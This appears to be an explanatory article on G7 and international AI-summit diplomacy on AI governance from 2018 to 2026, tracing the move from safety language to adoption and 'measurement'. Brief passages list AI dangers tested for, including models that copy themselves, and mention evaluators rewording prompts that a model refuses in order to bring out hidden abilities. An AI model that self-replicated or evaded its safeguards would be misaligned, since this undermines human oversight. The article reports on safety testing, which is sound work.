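# G7 summit diplomacy on AI governance since the start of the second Trump administration

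## The G7 and its work on AI before 2025

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of rich democracies: the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. The European Union also takes part. The group's leaders meet once a year and have made promises about artificial intelligence at most of their summits since 2018. Six of the countries held the first summit in 1975, at Rambouillet in France, after the oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others excluded it for annexing Crimea. China, which leads AI development alongside the United States, has never been a member. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, the seven countries accounted for about 45 percent of the world economy in 2025.

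### How the G7 produces a text

The G7 has no charter, no secretariat and, in the words of the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), "no legal existence". The country that holds the presidency hosts the summit, pays for the meetings, sets the agenda and decides which outsiders to invite. The presidency changes hands every January. Italy had it in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. The host also chooses which ministers meet. Italy convened the first meeting of G7 defence ministers in 2024, and Canada did not hold a second.

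Most of the drafting happens well before the leaders arrive. Each leader has a "sherpa", a senior adviser who negotiates the summit texts with counterparts from the other six countries and the EU. In France this is the president's diplomatic adviser. Deputies called sous-sherpas help them, and working groups of officials prepare the ministers' meetings, according to the German development ministry's *What is the G7 and how does it operate?*. France's 2026 presidency has seven ministerial tracks (foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs) and almost 60 working groups. Digital ministers handle most of the AI work, but leaders have also given AI tasks to labour ministers, and energy ministers agreed a work plan on AI and electricity in October 2025. Leaders often agree only on a mandate, and ministers produce the document months later.

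Members usually decide by consensus, according to *About G7*, an overview on a site that collects the group's documents. In practice any one government can keep a sentence out of a joint text. Negotiators who want to keep a topic in the text tend to weaken the verb, so it matters whether leaders "commit to" something, "welcome" it or merely "acknowledge" it.

A government faces no penalty for ignoring a G7 text it has signed. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* argues that although the texts are not legally binding, other countries and international organisations look to them because of the members' combined weight. The only regular check comes from an outside body, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which counts the commitments in each text and estimates how far members kept them.

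### Joint declarations and chair's statements

A joint declaration (or joint statement) is a text that every government named in it has agreed to. A chair's statement, sometimes called a chair's summary, is the presidency's own account of a meeting. The two are easy to confuse because both are published under the G7's name and written in a similar style.

In 2019, France and Canada wanted an international panel on AI, and France raised the proposal when it hosted the G7 digital ministers in Paris that May. In the meeting's *Chair's Summary*, France recorded "expressions of interest" from Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union. Together with the two sponsors, that list included every G7 member except the United States. Because the summary was a chair's text, France could publish the list without American consent. In August, the G7 leaders met at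 Biarritz and issued a joint text with four guest countries, the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019). By then the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI, and the leaders jointly did no more than "acknowledge" it as "an initiative proposed by Canada and France".

The chair's summary omits the United States but records no American objection. A year later, an Associated Press report carried by Inquirer Technology, *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), explained that the first Trump administration had been the only holdout in the G7, arguing that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation.

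A chair's statement does not prove that the leaders disagreed. At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, a Canadian official told reporters that there would be no joint statement on Ukraine because the United States had wanted weaker language. Global News reported in *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025) that Canada would instead put the other leaders' stronger wording in its chair's statement, which needs no consensus. Yet Kirton wrote that same evening, in *The Significant Performance of the G7's 2025 Kananaskis Summit* (2025), that all the leaders had agreed to the text of the chair's statement, including the passage on Ukraine. Without a participant's account, a reader cannot tell from such a document which leaders supported which passages.

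### From Charlevoix to the Global Partnership on AI

G7 leaders made no commitments on AI before 2018, according to *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025). That June, at Charlevoix in Quebec, they adopted the 12-point *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Much of it concerned work and equality, including retraining for people whose jobs might change, bringing more women into AI, and help for small companies that wanted to use the technology. The leaders also promised to encourage industry research on safety and to support "voluntary codes of conduct" for digital security. The last point, on trade, opposed forced technology transfer and rules that make companies disclose source code, both long-standing American complaints about China.

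Nearly every point begins with a verb such as "promote", "support" or "encourage", so a government could meet most of them with programmes it already had. But the United States was part of the agreement under Donald Trump, whose first administration did not object to G7 texts on AI in principle.

The first Trump administration objected to anything that looked like a regulator, including in the negotiations over the Global Partnership on AI. The United States joined the partnership in May 2020, when it held the G7 presidency and technology ministers launched the partnership by video. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, gave the Associated Press two reasons for joining. He said Chinese companies were trying to shape United Nations standards on facial recognition and surveillance. He also said the partnership had changed during the negotiations, in which the American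 side had pushed to establish that it would neither set standards nor make policy. So there is a precedent for rivalry with China bringing Washington back into a G7 project on AI, though the other members had to give up any rule-making role for the new body.

After that, AI almost disappeared from the leaders' texts. Kirton finds no commitments on it in 2020, one in 2021 and none in 2022.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

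ChatGPT and its competitors put AI back on the G7's agenda. At Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and to hold its discussions before the end of the year. They named it the Hiroshima AI Process, and it was to have help from the Global Partnership and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body that does research and sets standards for mostly wealthy countries.

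In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* of 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct, and called on developers to commit to the code. Digital ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has 11 actions, and the one on testing is the most specific. Developers should look for risks throughout a system's life, and above all before release. They should use their own testers and independent outsiders, including "red teams" that attack a system on purpose to find its faults. The dangers they should have in mind include:

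- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, with the proviso that these can also serve defence;
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- bias, disinformation and breaches of privacy;
- a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city".

The list is fairly demanding for a voluntary text from 2023. The item on self-copying models came from a concern that many officials then considered science fiction.

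Under other actions, developers should watch for misuse and newly found weaknesses after release, for instance by paying outsiders who report them. They should publish a report on every significant new model, including its limits and safety test results, and share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other companies, governments and researchers. They should document and disclose how they manage risk, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and their own staff. Where technically feasible, they should mark AI-generated content so that users can recognise it. The remaining actions concern research on risks, work on problems such as climate and health, international technical standards, and the protection of personal data and copyright.

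The code lets each company decide almost entirely for itself how much of this to do. It uses "as appropriate" and similar phrases throughout. It has no threshold for what counts as an advanced system, no deadline and no inspector, and each jurisdiction may apply the actions in its own way. The governments presented the code as something for developers to follow while the governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. They also promised monitoring tools, which led to the reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD later published.

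Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024 and mostly built on Japan's work. At the Apulia summit in June, the leaders promised more compatible national rules, an action plan on AI at work and help for small firms adopting AI. They also said they would work towards a "brand" for organisations that take part in the reporting framework. In the wording that Kirton reproduces, the brand identifies organisations that are "voluntarily participating in and implementing" the framework, and no one is assigned to verify their answers. The French Foreign Ministry therefore overstates the brand when it describes it as a mechanism to certify organisations that "successfully apply" the code. Italy's other legacy was the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which the G7 digital ministers credited in May 2026 with deepening partnerships with Africa.

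### Bletchley, Seoul and the safety institutes

Two days after the leaders welcomed the code, a separate series of AI safety summits began in Britain. These included more countries than the G7 but had a narrower subject, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, agreed to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that such models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but did not agree on any rules.

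A smaller group met on the second day to discuss more practical matters. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, lists the participants as the G7 members including the EU, plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore, and ten AI companies. China was not in this group. The governments accepted a growing role in seeing that models developed in their countries undergo outside tests, before and after release, for dangers to national security and public safety. They also planned to share the results, when it was safe to do so, with other countries where a model would be used. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body to do such testing, and the United States announced its own the same week.

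South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The same ten countries and the EU declared that they intended to link their institutes, and sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish the level of risk at which they would hold a model back. At Apulia a month later, the G7 leaders also committed to deepen coordination between their AI institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed, held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, after Trump had won the election, and the United States chaired it.

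### The change of American policy in January 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted that the G7 announced its code the same day. The two had common roots, and Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement from one of the American developers that backed the code, described it as building on the promises companies had made at the White House in July. Unlike the voluntary code, the order had legal force. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training runs and safety tests, and agencies to write guidance on testing. Biden also directed American diplomats to press for an international framework on AI risks.

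Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, in a general order cancelling many Biden-era measures. Some accounts, such as AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*, wrongly attribute the revocation to the order Trump signed three days later. That later order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), set out what would replace Biden's. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *EO Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, it gave officials 180 days to write a plan to "enhance America's global AI dominance" and required them to review what agencies had done under Biden's policy. There were no new rules for developers at that point.

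The Hiroshima code was voluntary everywhere, so it did not depend on Biden's order, and neither did the companies' own promises. But the order had required American developers to share safety information with public authorities, which was part of what the code only requested. That requirement ended with the order.

The testing plans from Bletchley were vulnerable to a change of administration in Washington. They made each government responsible for the models developed on its own soil, and of the ten companies present, all but France's Mistral AI were American or American-owned. The plans therefore relied heavily on the American institute, which the Commerce Department had created to carry out the department's work under Biden's order. Congress had never given the institute its own legal basis. The institute stayed open after 20 January, but the new administration would now decide what it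 tested and how much it told the allies.

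## The AI summits in Paris and New Delhi and the renamed network of safety institutes

Three weeks after Trump returned to office, France hosted the third of the AI summits that had begun at Bletchley, and two of the seven G7 countries refused to sign its declaration. France had already moved the series away from safety before any American official spoke. It had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and expanded it. Britain had capped attendance in 2023 at 100 people from about 30 countries. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. President Emmanuel Macron also used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

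### The Paris declaration

The governments that signed in Paris wanted AI to be "inclusive and sustainable". They hoped to make it more accessible to poorer countries, keep its development "transparent", "safe" and "secure and trustworthy", and limit its environmental costs, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. CSIS found few concrete actions in the text. The signatories agreed to launch a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, do more work on AI's environmental impact, and set up a network of observatories to study its effect on jobs. Published counts of the signatories, which included China, differ slightly, but most are around 60.

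The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so the available explanations are second-hand. CSIS cites reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report that Washington had set conditions that the text not mention existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity), environmental impact or the United Nations. If the Times was right, France ignored at least the condition on environmental impact, since the declaration's title refers to sustainability and "the planet".

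Britain explained at the time why it had not signed the Paris declaration, and repeated its reasons five months later in a letter from the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but had found too little "practical clarity on global governance", and thought that the declaration did not deal with the harder questions about national security. Britain was not boycotting the summit, since it signed separate agreements there on sustainability and cybersecurity.

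Not everyone believed this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the text. *The Paris AI Summit*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, attributes the refusal partly to strategic alignment with Washington. Downing Street denied this and said the decision was "about our own national interest".

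The Paris declaration was much weaker on risk than Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm from frontier models. It included "safe" only in a list of qualities AI should have. CSIS concluded that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, a slight overstatement given that list. Ó hÉigeartaigh found only "the most cursory allusion" to Bletchley's aims in a draft that leaked on the summit's first morning.

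The Paris programme also differed from those of the earlier summits, which were partly meant to let AI companies present and compare their safety plans. Many of the companies that had made promises in Seoul had kept them by the time of the Paris summit, according to CSIS, but none presented its safety framework on the official stage. Presentations on security threats and company frameworks took place in hotels around the city instead. The first *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, had come out a week before the summit. The organisers put the discussion of it in what RUSI's commentary calls "a back room".

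### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on 11 February. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he began by telling the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the preferred partner for other countries; excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off; American AI had to stay free of ideological bias; and the administration would make sure that workers benefited.

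Vance warned that governments that restricted AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He also said that the people who demand regulation most aggressively are often those who already dominate the market, so politicians should ask whether a proposed safety rule would help the public or the incumbent. This is a reasonable question to ask about any industry that wants to be regulated, but a rule can suit a large company and still address a real danger. The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative news site, quotes Vance as saying that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

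Vance spent much of the speech criticising Europe. He objected to the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and to its data protection law, which he said burdened small firms with endless compliance costs. He warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

Alongside his criticism, Vance said that the world needed "international regulatory regimes", provided that they fostered AI and did not strangle it. He also offered to work with allies to protect AI and chips from theft and to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries, saying that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He did not name China in this passage, but CSIS and others took it as the target. In its first major speech on AI abroad,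 the administration therefore rejected safety as a reason for governments to work together and proposed security against a rival instead.

Vance left before the next speech, by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. But the Europeans had already moved some way towards his position. Von der Leyen announced that the EU would add €50 billion to a private pledge of €150 billion for AI. According to the German broadcaster DW, Macron said that he too favoured cutting red tape, but added that people would not trust AI without some regulation.

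### The New Delhi declaration

After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end. India, which had co-chaired in Paris, hosted the next one in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit. It was larger than the Paris summit, with 300,000 visitors. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by participants from Brookings, another Washington think tank, describes it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

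This time the United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration. The text published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations fund for agriculture. They include every G7 member, as well as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, the figure given in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS.

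The declaration commits its endorsers to almost nothing. Six times they "take note of" initiatives such as a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of successful uses that others could copy, and a network of scientific institutions. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. They call themselves "committed" in only one sentence, about "advancing our shared aspirations". In the paragraph on security they recognise the importance of secure systems, voluntary industry-led measures and "appropriate policy frameworks". They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, an optional shared library of testing tools and benchmarks open to anyone. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration.

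| Summit | Who endorsed the text | US | UK | China | Danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 governments and blocs | No | No | Yes | AI should be "safe" and "secure and trustworthy" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Potential security aspects" need more study |

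The drafters had also removed most of what the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris. The New Delhi text does not mention the United Nations, diversity or existential risk, and it discusses the environment only in terms of energy efficiency and demand for natural resources. The governments seem to have settled the wording beforehand, since a draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final version almost word for word.

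Britain's signature in New Delhi is harder to reconcile with its refusal to sign the Paris text a year earlier, which it had said was too vague about global governance and avoided hard questions of national security. The New Delhi text proposes no governance at all and does not mention national security. Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits, which fits the suspicion of alignment better than the official reason, though perhaps the government had decided that these declarations no longer mattered enough to fight over.

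The companies' promises had changed in the same direction. In Seoul they had promised to say at what level of risk they would hold a model back. In New Delhi they announced two voluntary commitments, one of which was to gather evidence on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* lists "global frontier AI companies" among the participants. Such data would be useful to labour ministries but has little to do with whether a model is too dangerous to release.

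### What the Americans said in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, who had represented the United States when it joined the Global Partnership on AI, led the US delegation as director of the White House's science and technology office. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance has to serve particular people and so "must be local", and that bureaucracies and central control would spoil the benefits of AI. He complained that the UN's new dialogue on AI and similar forums maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He also doubted that the summits had changed much beyond their names, which had gone from safety to action to impact.

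Kratsios took a harder line than Vance. In Paris the vice president had asked for friendlier international rules, whereas Kratsios rejected international rules altogether. He still accepted some regulation, calling for frameworks to earn the American public's trust, including protection for children and workers. He preferred rules for particular sectors and uses over general AI rules.

Kratsios offered American exports as an alternative to global governance. He defined real AI sovereignty as owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of one's own people, and he called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country. He said governments should buy the best American components now while their own companies catch up. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American firms' data centres. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI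 Impact Summit* (2026) lists the measures supporting these exports: the Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the export packages, the Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank, and Peace Corps volunteers would help with installation.

The argument depends on the buyer keeping access to what it has bought. A government can own a data centre outright and still rely on an American company, and on American law, for the model that runs in it. The order on Anthropic's models made that distinction important four months later.

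Brookings sees the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal governance. That is probably right, and it fits the terms on which Washington joined the Global Partnership in 2020. But the New Delhi text is weak evidence for it, because signing required nothing of the United States. Kratsios told the audience that countries gain nothing from joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, yet the declaration his government had just endorsed was itself largely symbolic.

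### New names for the institutes and their network

While the summits moved away from safety, the government institutes that test AI models kept working under new names. Britain was the first to make the change, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, according to CSIS. The new name matched Britain's stated reason for not signing the summit declaration, but it did not mean ministers had stopped worrying about the most extreme dangers. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", according to a RUSI commentary.

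In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's part in the New Delhi announcements was an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Industry would lead the work, which aimed to make agents secure and able to work with those of other companies.

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes founded it in November 2024 to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", according to its *Mission Statement* (2024). After a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to "evolving priorities"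 and the need for the science of measurement to keep up with the technology. The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the network's former name, and the benefits it lists are public trust, adoption, jobs and growth.

Washington may have asked for the new name, since the American body had dropped "safety" from its own six months earlier. No participant has confirmed this, and neither the announcement nor the network's later publications mention such a request. The network's members were still its ten founders, including the United States, but Britain became coordinator. Brookings wrote in March 2026 that the American centre still convened the network, but this appears to be out of date.

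### What the network has published

The American role in joint testing seems to have shrunk before the network changed its name. In a joint test, several institutes run the same checks on the same models and compare their methods. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, a trial run on a single model in November 2024, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

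The second test examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and Britain as the leaders and lists no American body among the other participants. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists no American body for the third test either. The Americans were no longer leading, though the lists do not quite prove that they stayed away, because Japan AISI counts ten participating countries where the other lists have nine names.

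In their third and most ambitious exercise, the institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. They published the results in July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The institutes did this safety work during the months when the leaders had stopped using the word "safety".

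Since the renaming, the network has mostly published advice on method. In February 2026 it listed eight points on which its members agreed, including that testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and check models in several languages. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the renamed centre, issued the same list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the United States was still taking part.

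Fifteen months after founding the network to work on AI safety, the members also published five questions they had not settled. One was whether tests should use a "risk model", which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* defines as a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants pointed out that not every test is about risk, and a test of general ability may not need such a theory.

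They finished their first full guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. Much of its advice is sound and quite technical:

- Evaluators should check that a test is not "saturated", meaning that all the best models already score so highly that it no longer separates them.
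- They should consider whether a model saw the questions during training.
- They should compare the automatic marks with human judgement on a sample of answers.
- They should work to bring out a model's full ability, for instance by rewording prompts that it refuses, because a test with default settings can make a capable model look weak.

The last point matters for safety because a tester who does not try hard enough may wrongly report that a dangerous ability is absent.

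But the network's guide leaves out most tests for dangerous behaviour, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out "uplift" studies, which measure how much more a model helps a person do something, such as make a weapon, than an internet search does. The members say they may take up these subjects later, and they refer readers to existing guidance on several of them. After Seoul they planned to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Individual institutes have gone further than the joint guide. Canada's institute, for example, published advice on which findings about chemical, biological and cyber dangers evaluators should withhold.

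### Was it a retreat?

Critics of the Paris summit thought that governments had abandoned the subject of risk just as it was becoming urgent. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign the declaration, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than given it a lower priority. The New Delhi text, which does not mention risk at all, supports this view even more strongly.

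Some observers welcomed the change. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI argued that the earlier summits had concentrated on existential threats, and that the Paris declaration better reflected common concerns about human rights, sustainability and the future of work. On this view, governments had broadened the discussion, and Bletchley's agenda had been the exception. The argument is somewhat persuasive for Paris but less so for New Delhi, where the governments did not mention human rights.

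The defence that technical work continued under another name is stronger, since a good method for testing models is useful under any name. The institutes survived, the United States stayed in the network, and the July 2025 agent tests were more relevant to AI's dangers than the 2024 pilot. The plainer name may even have helped, because an administration that had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" could more easily fund "measurement".

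The Bletchley plan was for governments to develop better testing methods, ensure that models were tested before release, and share the results. The network's publications cover testing methods, but they do not show that allies received American findings about a new model in time to act on them. Institutes may well share such findings privately. The public record shows a political retreat from safety and continued technical cooperation that was narrower than the original plan.

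Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want the summits to focus on safety again. The RUSI commentary recommends a separate, narrower effort on the security risks of the most advanced models, starting with Britain and the United States and later including other allies. It argues that Washington would find this less threatening than broad regulation. It also suggests that a major security incident involving a powerful new model might make governments take the risks more seriously.

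## Kananaskis 2025: from AI risk to AI adoption

Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada hosted the first G7 summit of Trump's second term at Kananaskis from 15 to 17 June 2025. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris declaration four months earlier, agreed with the rest of the G7 on a text about AI.

The leaders agreed to six joint statements on single subjects and a short seventh on the war between Israel and Iran, instead of a communiqué, the long common document that usually closes a summit. Canada added its chair's summary. By Kirton's count, these came to about 6,100 words, compared with an average of nearly 20,000 for earlier summits. The format probably made it easier to agree on AI, because the dispute over Ukraine prevented only a statement on Ukraine. In a single communiqué, it could have held up everything else.

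Trump flew home on the second evening to deal with the Iran war, but the United States had accepted the texts on AI and quantum technology. The Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI, 2025), a research institute in Rome, called the agreement on technology a "digital exception" in a year when G7 members were divided on trade and geopolitics.

### The statement on AI for Prosperity

The *G7 Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (2025) is about 1,800 words long, and Global News described it as the leaders' most detailed statement on AI to date. The leaders started from the view that wider use of AI would make their countries richer, and most of the statement is about how to get more people to use it.

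For the public sector, Canada announced a "GovAI Grand Challenge" and a series of "Rapid Solution Labs" to work on whatever was stopping civil servants from using AI. The members would set up a G7 AI Network of government experts to plan how to expand successful projects and to compile a catalogue of open-source tools that governments could share. The leaders also told ministers to explore investments in large language models and digital infrastructure for government use.

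Small firms got the most space, including an annex called the AI Adoption Roadmap. The leaders promised to keep funding programmes that help these firms adopt AI, to publish a "blueprint" of policies and examples, and to expand exchanges of skilled workers and students. They also promised tools to increase business and customer trust in AI.

On energy, the leaders accepted that AI would put growing pressure on electricity grids and could affect prices. They argued that AI could also make energy systems more efficient, and gave ministers until the end of the year to write a work plan.

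The passage on developing countries mentions no sum of money. The leaders said they would "align" existing schemes, such as Italy's AI Hub and Germany's FAIR Forward, and would share knowledge and access to AI voluntarily and "on mutually agreed terms". They also promised to work in line with the United Nations Global Digital Compact. This is surprising if, as the Times reported, Washington had refused in Paris to accept any mention of the United Nations. Either the report was wrong or the Americans objected less to such a mention in a text they otherwise liked.

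The drafters also seem to have adjusted the language on equality. The 2018 Charlevoix text referred to "underrepresented populations" and "marginalized individuals". At Kananaskis, the leaders wanted to bring girls into technical education, along with "communities left behind by globalization", a phrase that sounds much more like Trump.

The word "risk" appears only once in the statement, where the leaders acknowledge developing countries' fears of "disruption and exclusion" from the technological revolution. Elsewhere they used "negative externalities", an economist's term for harm to outsiders, four times, including twice about energy. They mentioned challenges to job security in the creative industries, but Global News pointed out that they had no plan to prevent large-scale job losses. They did not discuss cyberattacks, loss of control or the use of AI to help make weapons, all of which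 Bletchley or the Hiroshima code had covered. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* called the near-absence of governance for the leading models "a notable omission", given the G7's earlier work on the code.

The leaders mentioned the Hiroshima process five times at Kananaskis. Japan's presidency had written the process's code of conduct for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, but the leaders now wanted to draw on it for tools that would help small firms reassure their customers. They promised to "raise awareness" of the reporting framework but did not ask any developer to join it.

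### The energy plan and the Montréal meeting

Energy ministers agreed the *G7 Energy and AI Work Plan* (2025) in Toronto on 31 October, two months before their deadline. They committed to securing reliable and affordable power for data centres, for example by placing them where the grid can best support them. They also wanted to protect data centres against "infiltration or influence". The plan applies "consistent with domestic priorities", so each country could choose its own energy sources. Kirton found no reference to climate change in it. Australia, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed the plan.

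The ministers for industry, digital affairs and technology met in Montréal on 8 and 9 December. The United States sent Michael Kratsios and an under secretary of commerce, according to BTA's *Canada G7 Industry* (2025). The *G7 2025 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* reports that several of the promised items were in place: Canada had launched the blueprint, the ministers had published a toolkit for small firms that use AI, and the G7 AI Network had started work and held its labs. The catalogue of shared tools and the plan for expanding government projects were still in preparation.

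The declaration deals with the developers of advanced AI in one short passage. The ministers "recognize the role" of the reporting framework, note "interest in its continued uptake", and encourage the OECD to help readers understand the companies' reports. They also favour building trust through "sector-specific and risk-based approaches". The United States and the EU could both accept this wording, because the United States prefers rules for particular sectors and the EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk.

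Canada made its more substantial agreements in Montréal with individual partners. It signed memorandums on AI and other digital matters with the EU, Germany and Britain. CFJC Today's *Canada wraps up G7 tech ministers' meeting after signing EU, U.K. deals* (2025) reported that no such deal with the United States was announced.

*The SME AI adoption blueprint*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), draws on OECD research into small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). It puts the share of firms using AI in 2025 at 20.5 percent in Britain, 12.2 percent in Canada and 9.25 percent in the United States, although national surveys differ too much for a reliable ranking. Large firms were more likely than small ones to use AI everywhere, nearly five times as likely in Italy and less than twice as likely in the United States.

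The blueprint uses an OECD scheme that sorts small firms into four types, from "novices" trying ready-made tools to "transformers" that run most of their operations with AI, and suggests different help for each. A novice may need basic training and affordable internet access, while a firm building its own application is more likely to lack computing power and specialists.

The other governments did not bind themselves to any of this advice. Canada wrote the blueprint with input from its partners, who then "welcomed" it. On broadband, for instance, the blueprint recommends clear targets for minimum speed, affordability and reliability. In their separate statement on the blueprint (2025), the G7 ministers omit these targets and only "see value in" continued investment. They also write that governments "may wish to" promote standards that suit small firms. This followed the leaders' instructions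 in the Roadmap, which had asked for recommendations that governments "can choose to implement".

### Counting the commitments

The G7 Research Group, which Kirton directs, splits each summit text into individual promises. One sentence can contain several. Kirton's yearly counts of AI promises show a burst in 2018, a gap, and then a rapid rise. The group later selects a few promises and checks whether members kept them. For the years up to 2024, the table includes the score for the one AI promise it assessed. The Apulia score comes from the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025).

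| Summit | AI commitments | Score of the assessed pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | 100% |
| US presidency, 2020 | 0 | – |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | 94% |
| Elmau, 2022 | 0 | – |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 47 | Three pledges: 94%, 88%, 88% |

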